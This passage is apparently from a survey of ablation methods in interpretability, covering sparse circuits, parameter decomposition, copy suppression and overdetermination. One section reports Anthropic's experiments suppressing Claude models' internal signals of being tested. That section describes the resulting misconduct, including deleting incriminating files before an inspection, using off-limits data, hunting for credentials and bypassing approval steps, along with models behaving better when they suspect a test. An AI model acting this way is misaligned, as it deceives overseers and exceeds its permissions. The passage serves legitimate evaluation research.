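Sparse training does not remove all redundancy. In the bracket circuit, two attention layers write nearly the same signal to the residual stream. Zeroing the second layer's signal raised the loss on general code by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues therefore left the second layer out of their description and strengthened the first to compensate.

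In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) examined redundancy in a model with sparse activity instead of sparse weights. The model has five layers of 8,192 MLP neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in each layer pass on their output at any token. They trained it on simple children's stories. For each of 16 prompts, they then searched for a circuit that predicts the next word, zeroing every MLP neuron outside the circuit. The median circuit needed 12 neurons to preserve 95% of the probability that the intact model gave to the right word. For one prompt, even 50 neurons were not enough.

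They also zeroed each circuit in the otherwise intact model. The percentages below are shares of the intact model's probability for the right word.

| Right word | Neurons in the circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 19 | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| "eat" | 11 | 95.6% | 19.8% |
| "read" | 10 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| "mirror" | 3 | 96.1% | 90.5% |

The three neurons for "mirror" are almost sufficient but hardly necessary. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that other pathways support the same word, so the circuit seems to be one branch of an OR gate.

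On the prompt for "door", a circuit of 20 neurons preserved 91% of the probability, but removing it still left 71%. Continuing the search gave a circuit of 49 neurons, which preserved only slightly more, 95%, but removing it left just 1.6%. The additional neurons evidently included most of the alternatives to the first 20.

The result for "mirror" could come from redundant neurons, but it could also come from the attention heads, which kept running in every test. The faithfulness score does not subtract the probability that remains when every MLP neuron is zeroed, so if the heads supply most of the answer by themselves, any three neurons would look both sufficient and unnecessary. Testing the model with all its MLP neurons removed would show whether the heads do this.

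The random control is also weak. Zeroing 11 random neurons left 99.8% of the probability for "eat", but only about one neuron in 1,000 is active at any token, so random neurons are usually inactive anyway. A fairer control would zero 11 neurons chosen at random from those active on the prompt.

### When pruning finds a different mechanism

A learned mask can also produce a circuit that solves the task in a way the full model does not. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's experiments with models trained on short stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task. The circuit had to produce "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, where the model would normally continue with "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy.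 On the real task, a circuit reached a similar loss with about ten nodes.

Another test used sentences about two people, in which "him" or "her" should match the first person. To find circuits, Drori used only sentences where the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, but many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test gave the right word almost no probability, apparently because they relied on the second name.

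The replacement value may have caused some of these failures. Drori used zeros because they gave smaller circuits than means, but later suspected that means would have been more faithful. Normalisation also contributed by amplifying the few signals that remained after pruning. When Drori prevented this, circuits had to be much larger. Drori regards the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training.

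One of the researchers behind parameter decomposition suggested another explanation in a comment on the post. A search over thousands of nodes can produce almost any result by removing important nodes whose effects cancel out. The researcher recommended removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the nodes instead of all of them at once.

### Learning how far each piece can be removed

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* applies this idea to the weights of an already trained network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so a piece need not correspond to a neuron.

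A piece's causal importance, g, measures how much of it must stay in the network to preserve the output on a particular input. If g is 0, removing any amount of the piece, alone or together with other unimportant pieces, should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the whole piece must stay. If g is 0.95, up to 5% of it can be removed. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict these values for each input.

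At each training step, every piece is multiplied by a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore lies somewhere between g and 1. Adding up the masked pieces gives new weights W′, and training minimises

D(output with W′, output with W) + β × Σ gᵖ

where D measures the difference between the outputs, W is the original weights, and β and p are positive constants. The first term penalises importance values that are too low, because removing a needed piece changes the output. The second penalises values that are higher than necessary. Further terms keep the sum of the pieces close to the original weights and repeat the random test one layer at a time.

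The masks take values between full removal and none because pieces with opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both completely leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that always removed every supposedly unimportant piece could rate both as unimportant. With random masks of 0.9 and 0.2, they contribute 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 instead of 0. This changes the output, so training has to raise their importance.

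Random masks also discourage solutions that use a separate piece for every input. Such pieces could reproduce the network well if only the right piece were active for each input. But random masks leave many of the others partly active, so the pieces' combined output is too large and points in the wrong direction.

A piece's causal importance can differ from its ablation effect when the network has a backup. If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, ablating just one of them has no effect. But they cannot both have a causal importance of 0, because some random masks would then remove nearly all of both. Training could result in an importance of 1 for A and 0 for B, or the reverse, since both satisfy the definition. An importance of 1 therefore would not prove that the network normally uses that piece. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also note that a piece can be causally important even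 if self-repair would preserve the output without it.

### Toy models and a small language model

They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew in advance. The simplest network compresses five inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input has its own column of weights, so the weights should divide into five pieces. The method had 20 pieces available but used only five. Their directions matched those of the true columns almost perfectly, and their lengths averaged 99.3% of the true lengths.

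A second network had an extra layer that passed the two hidden numbers on unchanged. The method correctly found two pieces for this layer, instead of one for each of the five inputs. A third network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, so each neuron contributed to several of them. The method divided the weights entering the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. Unlike removing a neuron, removing one of these pieces would mainly affect a single function.

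The third network is a weaker test than the others because Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey were initially unsure of the right answer for the weights leaving the neurons. An earlier method had divided those weights into 100 pieces. The new method found 50 pieces that always worked together, a result the researchers consider more accurate. In versions with two or three layers, the results depended somewhat on the random starting values.

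In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a larger team at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained with masks chosen to do as much damage as possible, as well as random ones. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 of them had any importance at a given token. In further runs, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the number available increased eightfold, which suggests that the method was not simply producing narrower pieces.

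The team measured how well the model predicted text as they removed the unimportant pieces. They matched each result to the point in training when the original model had predicted text equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
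| Unimportant pieces removed completely | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows that the model lost much of what it had learned late in training when pieces were removed, even though the losses look similar. Deliberately harmful removals did far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing the wrong combination of seemingly unimportant pieces can therefore ruin the model.

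The team does not consider complete resistance to such attacks desirable. An unrestricted search can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise, as the comment on Drori's post explains. The team reduced this problem here by allowing only one pattern of removal for a whole batch of text. It is still unclear how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

The decomposition also suggests that attention heads are sometimes the wrong parts to remove. In the second layer, one pair of pieces directs attention to recent words in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Ablating a single head would remove only part of that mechanism, along with anything else the head does.

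### What carries over to ordinary networks

A circuit found in a weight-sparse model is direct evidence only about that model. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they hope that both kinds learn similar circuits. In support, they note that the failure on long lists also occurred in dense models. They also note that both kinds predict many of the same tokens poorly. These observations are consistent with similar circuits, but different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes.

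They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model can therefore respond to the translated signal, but it may do so through a mechanism it does not normally use, as happened with the planted pathways.

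Other comparisons give less reason to expect the same circuits. Sheng and Fu compared dense and 75% sparse versions of a transformer trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. The two versions' circuits shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline. They shared many more attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when ties in the ranking of heads were broken at random. As with the copying circuits in the Pythia models, low overlap does not rule out a shared mechanism.

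*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for many single weights in sparse models but not in dense ones. Deleting weights after training does not produce the same simplicity. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), deleting 70% of an image classifier's weights made its circuits larger.

Korznikov and colleagues offer a possible reason why dense networks are harder to take apart. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, which has 8,192 neurons. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron combined signals from about 150 sparse ones. If ordinary networks are similar, removing one neuron slightly damages many functions without completely removing any, so we learn little about any single function by ablating it.

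Parameter decomposition avoids the problem of transfer because it analyses the ordinary network itself. However, the pieces it learns may not be the ones the network uses. As the Goodfire team acknowledges, reproducing the network's behaviour is necessary but not sufficient to show that they are. The importance values also depend on how strongly training penalises them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey suggest testing the method by inserting a known mechanism into a language model, such as a layer that passes its input on unchanged, and checking whether the method recovers it.

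## Suppressing signals of being tested in Claude models

A language model may behave better in a safety test because it detects signs that it is being tested. The test would then overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checks for this by weakening the internal signals associated with test recognition and scoring the model's behaviour again. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

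Claude models often say that they suspect a test, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. Claude models can also recognise a test without saying so. In audits of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of recognition, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns after excluding scenarios that mentioned evaluation. The figure was about 0.3% in internal coding sessions, though those generally involved lower stakes.

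### Weakening a direction

Auditors first need a direction in the model's activation space that is associated with test recognition. They can find one by recording the model's activations on pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. They can also pick sparse autoencoder features that respond to relevant text, such as descriptions of fake or fictional situations. The auditors then subtract some of this direction from the residual stream while the model works through a scenario, and compare its behavior with that of the unaltered model.

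This is not quite the same as removing the direction. If h is the model's activity and v is a direction of length 1, then

subtraction: h′ = h − s × v

removal: h′ = h − (h·v) × v

where h·v is the strength of the signal along v, and s is an amount that the auditors choose. Removal takes out exactly as much of the signal as there is, while subtraction takes out the same amount everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal has a strength of 1 in ordinary use:

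| | Obvious test | Subtle test |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signal | 4 | 2 |
| After subtracting 3 | 1 | −1 |
| After removing the direction | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 3 lowers the signal in the obvious test to its level in ordinary use, but it lowers the signal in the subtle test well below that level, much like the doses beyond removal described earlier. Later layers might then respond as if the situation were unmistakably real, or in a way that no natural input would produce. Even removing the signal overshoots slightly here, because the signal is not zero in ordinary use.

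Both interventions also leave every component running, so later layers may rebuild the signal from the text of the scenario. Ablating the heads that detect tests might prevent this, but it would also remove everything else those heads do.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing 14 directions one at a time, ten from a sparse autoencoder and four from contrasting texts. The main test used honeypots, scenarios that seem to give the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model could act before an inspection to delete files that would incriminate it.

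| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, unaltered model | Misconduct, unaltered model | Highest misconduct after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Scenarios about financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing many of them caused little or no misconduct. Without any suppression, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios, so the newer model behaved better than Sonnet 4 even with its test recognition weakened.

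As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random autoencoder features. Suppressing them also reduced mentions of tests, though by less, and never led to misconduct in the honeypots. This is good evidence that the misconduct didn't come from disturbing the model alone. However, the random features matched the other autoencoder features in size but not the four directions from contrasting texts, so the control is less informative about those directions.

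Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which another model puts Claude through long, varied scenarios and a model scores the transcripts. Across 50 scenarios, suppressing either a feature for "fake or suspicious content" or the contrast between fictional and real situations increased several kinds of misconduct. The strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one scenario, the altered model trained a system on user data marked as off limits, while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic says the increase came mostly from the model going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and it did not see the model pursue harmful goals of its own.

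Some evidence came from the model's unaltered behaviour. The feature for fake or suspicious content had become more active on honeypots during training. In 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, the activity of this and three related features predicted which answers contained misconduct only slightly better than chance, even among answers that did not mention a test. These correlations cannot prove that the features caused the good conduct, but they avoid the problem of unnatural internal states, and they suggest that test recognition accounts for a small part of the variation in conduct.

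The earlier version was also more sensitive to suppression, and with some directions suppressed, it misbehaved in the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's conduct partly in ways that do not depend on recognising tests.

### Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on some prompts that resembled honeypots, but left these out when training its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Suppressing test recognition in Opus 4.5 had little effect on misconduct. This fits the idea that training on obvious tests teaches a model to rely on recognising them, although the two models also differed in other ways.

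Three system cards from 2026 repeat the automated audit with suppression. Their controls are contrasts between irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

| Model | Directions that clearly increased misconduct | Effect of control directions on misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 | Much smaller |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 of 3 | Smaller or not significant |
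| Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 3 | Comparable or smaller |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys it when Anthropic suppressed its signals of being tested. But in separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero. Suppression did not change the model's accuracy on two sets of biology questions, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding knowledge because it recognised a test.

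The blackmail result is less reassuring than it looks, because suppression only weakened Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic used a second model to translate samples of Opus 4.6's internal activity into words, and searched these for signs of recognition. Suppression nearly eliminated the model's statements that it was being tested, but unspoken recognition remained fairly common. The test therefore doesn't show how the model would behave with no recognition at all.

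For Mythos Preview, the largest increase was again in cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than unaltered versions of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes an intervention at a tenth of the strength used for the two previous models. Suppressing just one of the directions both reduced mentions of tests and increased misconduct. Anthropic had derived that direction from descriptions of agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Suppressing it made the model more likely to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation and to bypass steps that required approval.

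The control directions did not consistently change how often Mythos 5 mentioned tests, but some affected misconduct about as much as the test-recognition direction did. The drop in mentions was therefore specific to that direction, but the rise in misconduct may not have been. In many of the most affected transcripts, the model noted a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that recognizing tests may help the model act on its concerns more than notice them. A general disturbance to the model could also weaken the link between its reasoning and its actions.

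Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 likewise says that recognising a test has modest effects on the model's behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates this recognition. It also warns that most of the scoring models belong to the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### What else the direction may carry

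A direction that responds to tests may also represent caution about harm, so subtracting it could make the model less careful even in situations it treats as real. Anthropic considered this for Sonnet 4.5 and thought it unlikely, partly because the contrasting texts did not mention good or bad behaviour. That argument is weaker for the most effective direction in Mythos 5, which concerns an agent that behaves differently when unobserved, because that is bad behaviour.

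Suppressing a direction can also change the model's manner. Aranguri and Bloom found that suppressing the direction that contrasts a test with a conversation, which had the strongest effect in Opus 4.6, may make a model more friendly and conversational. Anthropic saw the same in some of its own experiments. A friendlier model might agree to more harmful requests for reasons unrelated to tests.

Misconduct may also increase because suppression impairs the model's reasoning. When suppression led Sonnet 4.5 to delete the incriminating files, the model did not discuss the deletion first, which is unusual for misconduct in the unaltered model. Anthropic suggests that the model may have simply performed every available action, or that the intervention had damaged its reasoning. Anthropic discarded garbled answers, but this catches only severe damage. Controls that make an equally large change in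 a random direction help with milder damage, but such a change may disturb the model's reasoning less than one in a direction that the model uses heavily.

A test at one strength cannot establish what a direction normally does, because changing the strength of the intervention can reverse its effect. In one coding session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Anthropic found that both weakening and strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced this behaviour. The model did the task by ordinary means when the feature was weakened, and refused more often when it was strengthened. In other scenarios, a moderate increase in such a feature produced more misconduct and a larger increase produced less.

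### Models with a known response to tests

Nobody knows how Claude would behave in these scenarios if it didn't suspect a test, so the audits' results can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to behave differently in tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) trained a language model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. The model also learned that a particular cue always meant a test.

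They then used contrasting prompts to derive a direction from the model as it was before this training. Suppressing test recognition along this direction made the trained model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. Auditors can therefore use the method to uncover test-dependent behaviour without knowing how the model acquired it. Anthropic used contrasting prompts from this work for two of the four directions it tested in Opus 4.6.

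Type hints are a good choice because they have nothing to do with ethics. Suppressing a direction that carried only caution about harm should not affect them, so such caution does not easily explain the result. General damage is harder to rule out, since a model that had become worse at coding might also leave out optional type hints. The training also created an unusually direct link between a cue and a habit. In Claude, recognizing a test may depend on many details of the scenario and affect behavior in several ways, so a method that works on the trained model could still miss much of that recognition.

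### Interpreting a change or its absence

If suppressing a direction increases misconduct, the model's good conduct in that test depends on something the direction carries. The evidence that this is test recognition is stronger when the same intervention also reduces unspoken recognition, when several differently constructed directions have the same effect, and when control directions do not. The results for the early version of Mythos Preview meet the last two conditions better than those for Mythos 5.

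Even a convincing increase in misbehavior does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Auditors choose scenarios that invite misconduct, and suppressing a signal may put the model in a state that ordinary use never produces. The 8–9% figure for Sonnet 4.5 still shows that some of its good conduct is fragile.

If a model behaves the same after signals of being tested are suppressed, its behavior may not depend on recognizing the test. But the suppression may also have been too weak, as the unspoken recognition in Opus 4.6 suggests, or the sample may have been too small to show an effect. If a model behaves well in all of 100 randomly chosen scenarios, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

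Suppressing test recognition could also have opposite effects that cancel out in the average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 uses decoded internal activity to study transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and behaved well, while in others it seemed to consider the environment fake and took an unauthorised action. Suppression might worsen conduct in the first group and improve it in the second.

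Anthropic offers two explanations for Opus 4.6's increased cooperation with misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary use than the tests suggest, or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse in any setting. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the second explanation should not be hard to test. Auditors could take harmful requests from real users, measure how often the unaltered model treats them as possible tests, and compare its refusals with and without suppression. If the model often treats these requests as possible tests, and refuses fewer of them under suppression, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

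## What the scores say about what a network values

A lower translation score and a rise in misconduct by Claude can both follow from an intervention inside a network, but they support very different conclusions. The ten cases compare as follows:

| Case | Part removed | Replacement value | Performance measure | Control | What the score can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and heads | One channel or attention head | Zero | Accuracy or translation quality | Random sets of channels, rotated axes | How much a network with fixed weights uses the part on the data tested |
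| Shapley values | Filters, in random orders | Mean | Accuracy | Random filters from the whole network | A filter's average contribution across partly ablated networks |
| Clusters and blocks | A neuron cluster or a block | Zeroed incoming weights, or a mean | Accuracy | Random groups from the same layer, or a shuffled disturbance | Whether the part matters more than an arbitrary change of the same size |
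| Name completion | Every attention head outside a circuit of 26 | Mean over sentences with three different names | Logit difference | A rival circuit of 13 heads | Whether the circuit is enough, on average, to favour the right name |
| Fitted constants | One head or MLP block | The least harmful constant | KL divergence from the intact model | Five other replacement values | How well the model could do without the part's information |
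| Self-repair | Name movers and other heads | Zero, a mean or a resampled value | Logits | Random sets of heads, frozen backups | How much of a lost contribution later parts make up for |
| Six tasks | A task's whole circuit | Zero, repeated with a mean | Accuracy | Random units, circuits for other tasks | Whether the model needs the circuit for one task more than for others |
| Planted pathways | None (swapping and steering) | Activity from another prompt, or an added direction | Whether the intended answer appears | Pathways switched off | Whether a success depended on the planted pathway |
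| Networks trained for removal | Nodes outside a circuit, or pieces of weight matrices | Mean for nodes, partial or full deletion for pieces | Task loss, or change in the output | Dense models, deliberately harmful deletions | Which parts are enough in that network, under the removals tested |
| Claude audits | Some of the signal of being tested | The signal minus a fixed amount | Misconduct | Random features, irrelevant contrasts | Whether good conduct in the test depends on something the direction carries |

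Most of these experiments remove the part under study and keep the rest. The main test for name completion keeps the circuit and removes the rest, so its score of 87% shows that the circuit alone is nearly enough to do the task on average, not that the model needs it.

The controls also differ in what they test. Random removals test whether removing any part would have done as much damage, shuffled disturbances test whether the size of the change explains the damage, and circuits for other tasks test whether every task needs the part. Only two experiments had a known right answer: the one with planted pathways and the one with the language model that researchers had trained to add more type hints in tests.

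Scores from different networks also can't be compared directly. Removing one block of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, while removing ten filters from Inception-v3 lowered it by 36 points. This difference doesn't show that filters are more important than blocks, because Ghorbani and Zou had picked the ten most valuable of 17,216 filters, and the two networks differ in how much redundancy they contain.

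### Four meanings of "value"

The statement that a network values one of its parts could mean at least four things:

- The loss on a task rises when the part is missing.
- The network's own output changes when the part is missing, for better or worse.
- The part earns a share of what all the parts achieve together.
- Later parts give its signal weight, so their outputs depend strongly on it.

When the intact network is wrong, the change in loss and the change in output can lead to different conclusions about a part. Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 80%, and removing a part swaps these probabilities. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so the part counts as harmful, but the KL divergence from the original output rises from 0 to 0.83, so it also counts as important. The heads whose removal improved SmolLM3's arithmetic are a real example.

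A component's share of the result can be much larger than the damage from removing it. Shapley's axioms define one kind of share. *Through the Looking Glass* instead defines a share as the amount each neuron or attention channel adds directly to the predicted token's logit. In a model with GPT-2 small's design, removing the components with the largest shares lowered the logit by only 42 to 50% of their combined shares, because the remaining components compensated.

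The same paper shows that different ways of counting the components behind a single prediction can give very different numbers. At the median, 53 components supplied 90% of the net contribution to the logit. Removing the top 13 was enough to change the prediction, and eight of the 46,080 components could produce it with everything else at that position set to zero.

A part can also matter to later parts without affecting the output much. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-70M, which can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit it reported did not show where that feature got its information. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on the feature instead of the output. The new circuit included features for particular numbers, which fed features for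 lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

Even if A affects B and B affects the output, A may not affect the output. Mueller illustrates this with a story about a hiker who sees a boulder rolling downhill, ducks and survives. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

The gain in the dose law is one way to measure how heavily a later part of the network weights a signal. However, the weight alignment that Ahmad and colleagues used to predict the gain was about equally good at predicting a unit's ordinary contribution. Gradients provide a different kind of measure, the sensitivity of the loss to a small change. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026) compared gradients with ablation effects in transformers trained on simple algorithms. The correlation was 0.73 for reversing a sequence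 but 0.32 for sorting one, and it was sometimes as low as −0.11. Removing components with small gradients could therefore destroy a model's performance.

### Heads that suppress the predicted word

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers, is especially hard to score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what it does on ordinary web text and found a process with three steps:

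1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

To test how much of the head's effect these steps explain, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. They do not explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly, and they don't know why training produces such heads.

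In name completion, the name that the model is about to repeat is usually the right one, so head 10.7 works against the right answer. It can still improve the model overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier components give a repeated word a probability of 90% when it is right only 70% of the time, and that the head lowers this probability to 70%. If the remaining probability goes to a single alternative, the losses are:

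| | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated word is right | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| The alternative is right | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Average, weighted by how often each is right | 0.76 | 0.61 |

A test that included only cases where the repeated word is right would count the head as harmful, although it lowers the average loss.

Judged by loss, head 10.7 has negative value for name completion and positive value for web text. Removing it changes the output in both cases. Its share of the logit difference in name completion is negative. How much weight later parts of the network give to its signal matters little, because most of its effect on the loss goes directly to the output. Whether the network values this head therefore depends on the text and the measure, and both must be specified.

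The head also affects the scores of other parts. According to McDougall and colleagues, the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair that occurs when the name movers are removed.

A part's contribution can change sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models prefer the repeated name for a period early in training. At the lowest point, Pythia-160M favoured the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on general text kept falling. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that promote the repeated name and replaced the heads' outputs with means from prompts without a repetition. This raised the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80 in the four models they tested.

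The head that later suppresses the repeated name was barely involved at this stage. In Pythia-160M, it directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Copying the head's final weights into early versions of three models recovered 35 to 68% of the improvement those models eventually made.

The clearest reversal came from replacing all activity at the second mention of the repeated name with a random vector of the same size. Early in training, this raised Pythia-160M's logit difference from −0.75 to 0.17, but in the finished model the same replacement lowered the difference from 3.79 to −0.34. An ablation score therefore describes one saved version of a model and may not hold for an earlier one.

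Many components of a network lower the logit of the token it predicts. Across 18 models, *Through the Looking Glass* found that the total contribution against the predicted token was typically seven times the net contribution in its favour. A researcher who ranks components by the absolute size of their contributions will therefore select many of these, and removing them can raise the token's logit.

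But the paper did not find circuits dedicated to suppressing a particular rival token. It compared pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token still had a positive net contribution, and lost because the winner's was larger. Removing eight components that suppressed the losing token made the model predict it in 8 to 26% of pairs, but would have done the same for any other token.

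This is compatible with copy suppression, because head 10.7 acts on whichever repeated word the model is about to predict rather than on one fixed competing word. The paper also examined single neurons and attention channels, so it could have missed a function that requires a whole attention head.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Even a part that matters for only one task may not be specialised for it, as the microprocessor experiment mentioned at the start shows. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors by forcing it to stay on, and recorded whether the chip could still draw the first frame of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

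| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the second row belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Yet they look like parts for particular games, and they would score very well on the specificity measure from the study of six tasks.

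Suppose one transistor carries a digit from one column to the next in a sum, and only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry before its first frame. Disabling the transistor then stops only *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game might need the same carry, and *Pitfall* might need it a minute later, after the experiment has ended. The result depends on which operations the three programs perform while starting.

The replacement value matters here too. A transistor stuck on can send a false signal, and forcing it off might have stopped different games. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then have pointed to that operation. This is an argument for testing language models on tasks that isolate one operation. A neuron that matters for addition but not for five other tasks may still perform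 a step that a seventh task shares.

### Effects with more than one cause

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, which Mueller traces to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. In its simplest form, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Overdetermination is a well-known problem for this idea. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break.

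In a network, this is the OR gate described earlier. In Mueller's example, two neurons activate a third, whose response levels off at high values, so removing either of the first two alone barely changes the third neuron's activity.

In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption. Removing the main part first can reveal a backup, but with true overdetermination there may be no main part to remove first. Mueller suggests testing combinations of parts, activating parts when they would normally be inactive, and using more varied data. For example, a neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms may have the same effect on questions about countries but different effects on other questions.

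One objection is that causes in a network usually add up, so each has at least a small measurable effect. Mueller accepts this and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers often keep only the parts whose effects exceed a threshold, so they can miss redundant causes whose individual effects are small.

*Through the Looking Glass* provides more evidence of redundancy. It searched twice for a small set of components that could produce a given prediction, starting once from the most important components and once from random ones. When both searches succeeded, the two sets had an average overlap of 0.31, and about a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. This shows that different sets can produce the same answer, but not that both were doing so in the intact model. The remaining components recalculated their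 outputs after everything else was removed, so one set may have been a backup.

Testing every combination would not be enough to establish how much a network relies on a subcircuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) did this for groups of neurons in language models from three families, and found that replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with resampled values led to completely conflicting conclusions about the same neurons.

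Ablation scores also depend on the inputs used. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), forcing attention to be uniform lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar data. The two effects correlated at only 0.24. The paper suggests that backup circuits may compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. A score of zero on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't need a part.

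Mueller also considers replacing the counterfactual theory. In one alternative, a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer. Mueller concludes that counterfactual tests are still the most useful, because researchers can change any activity inside a network and observe the result directly.

### Finding a fact and changing it

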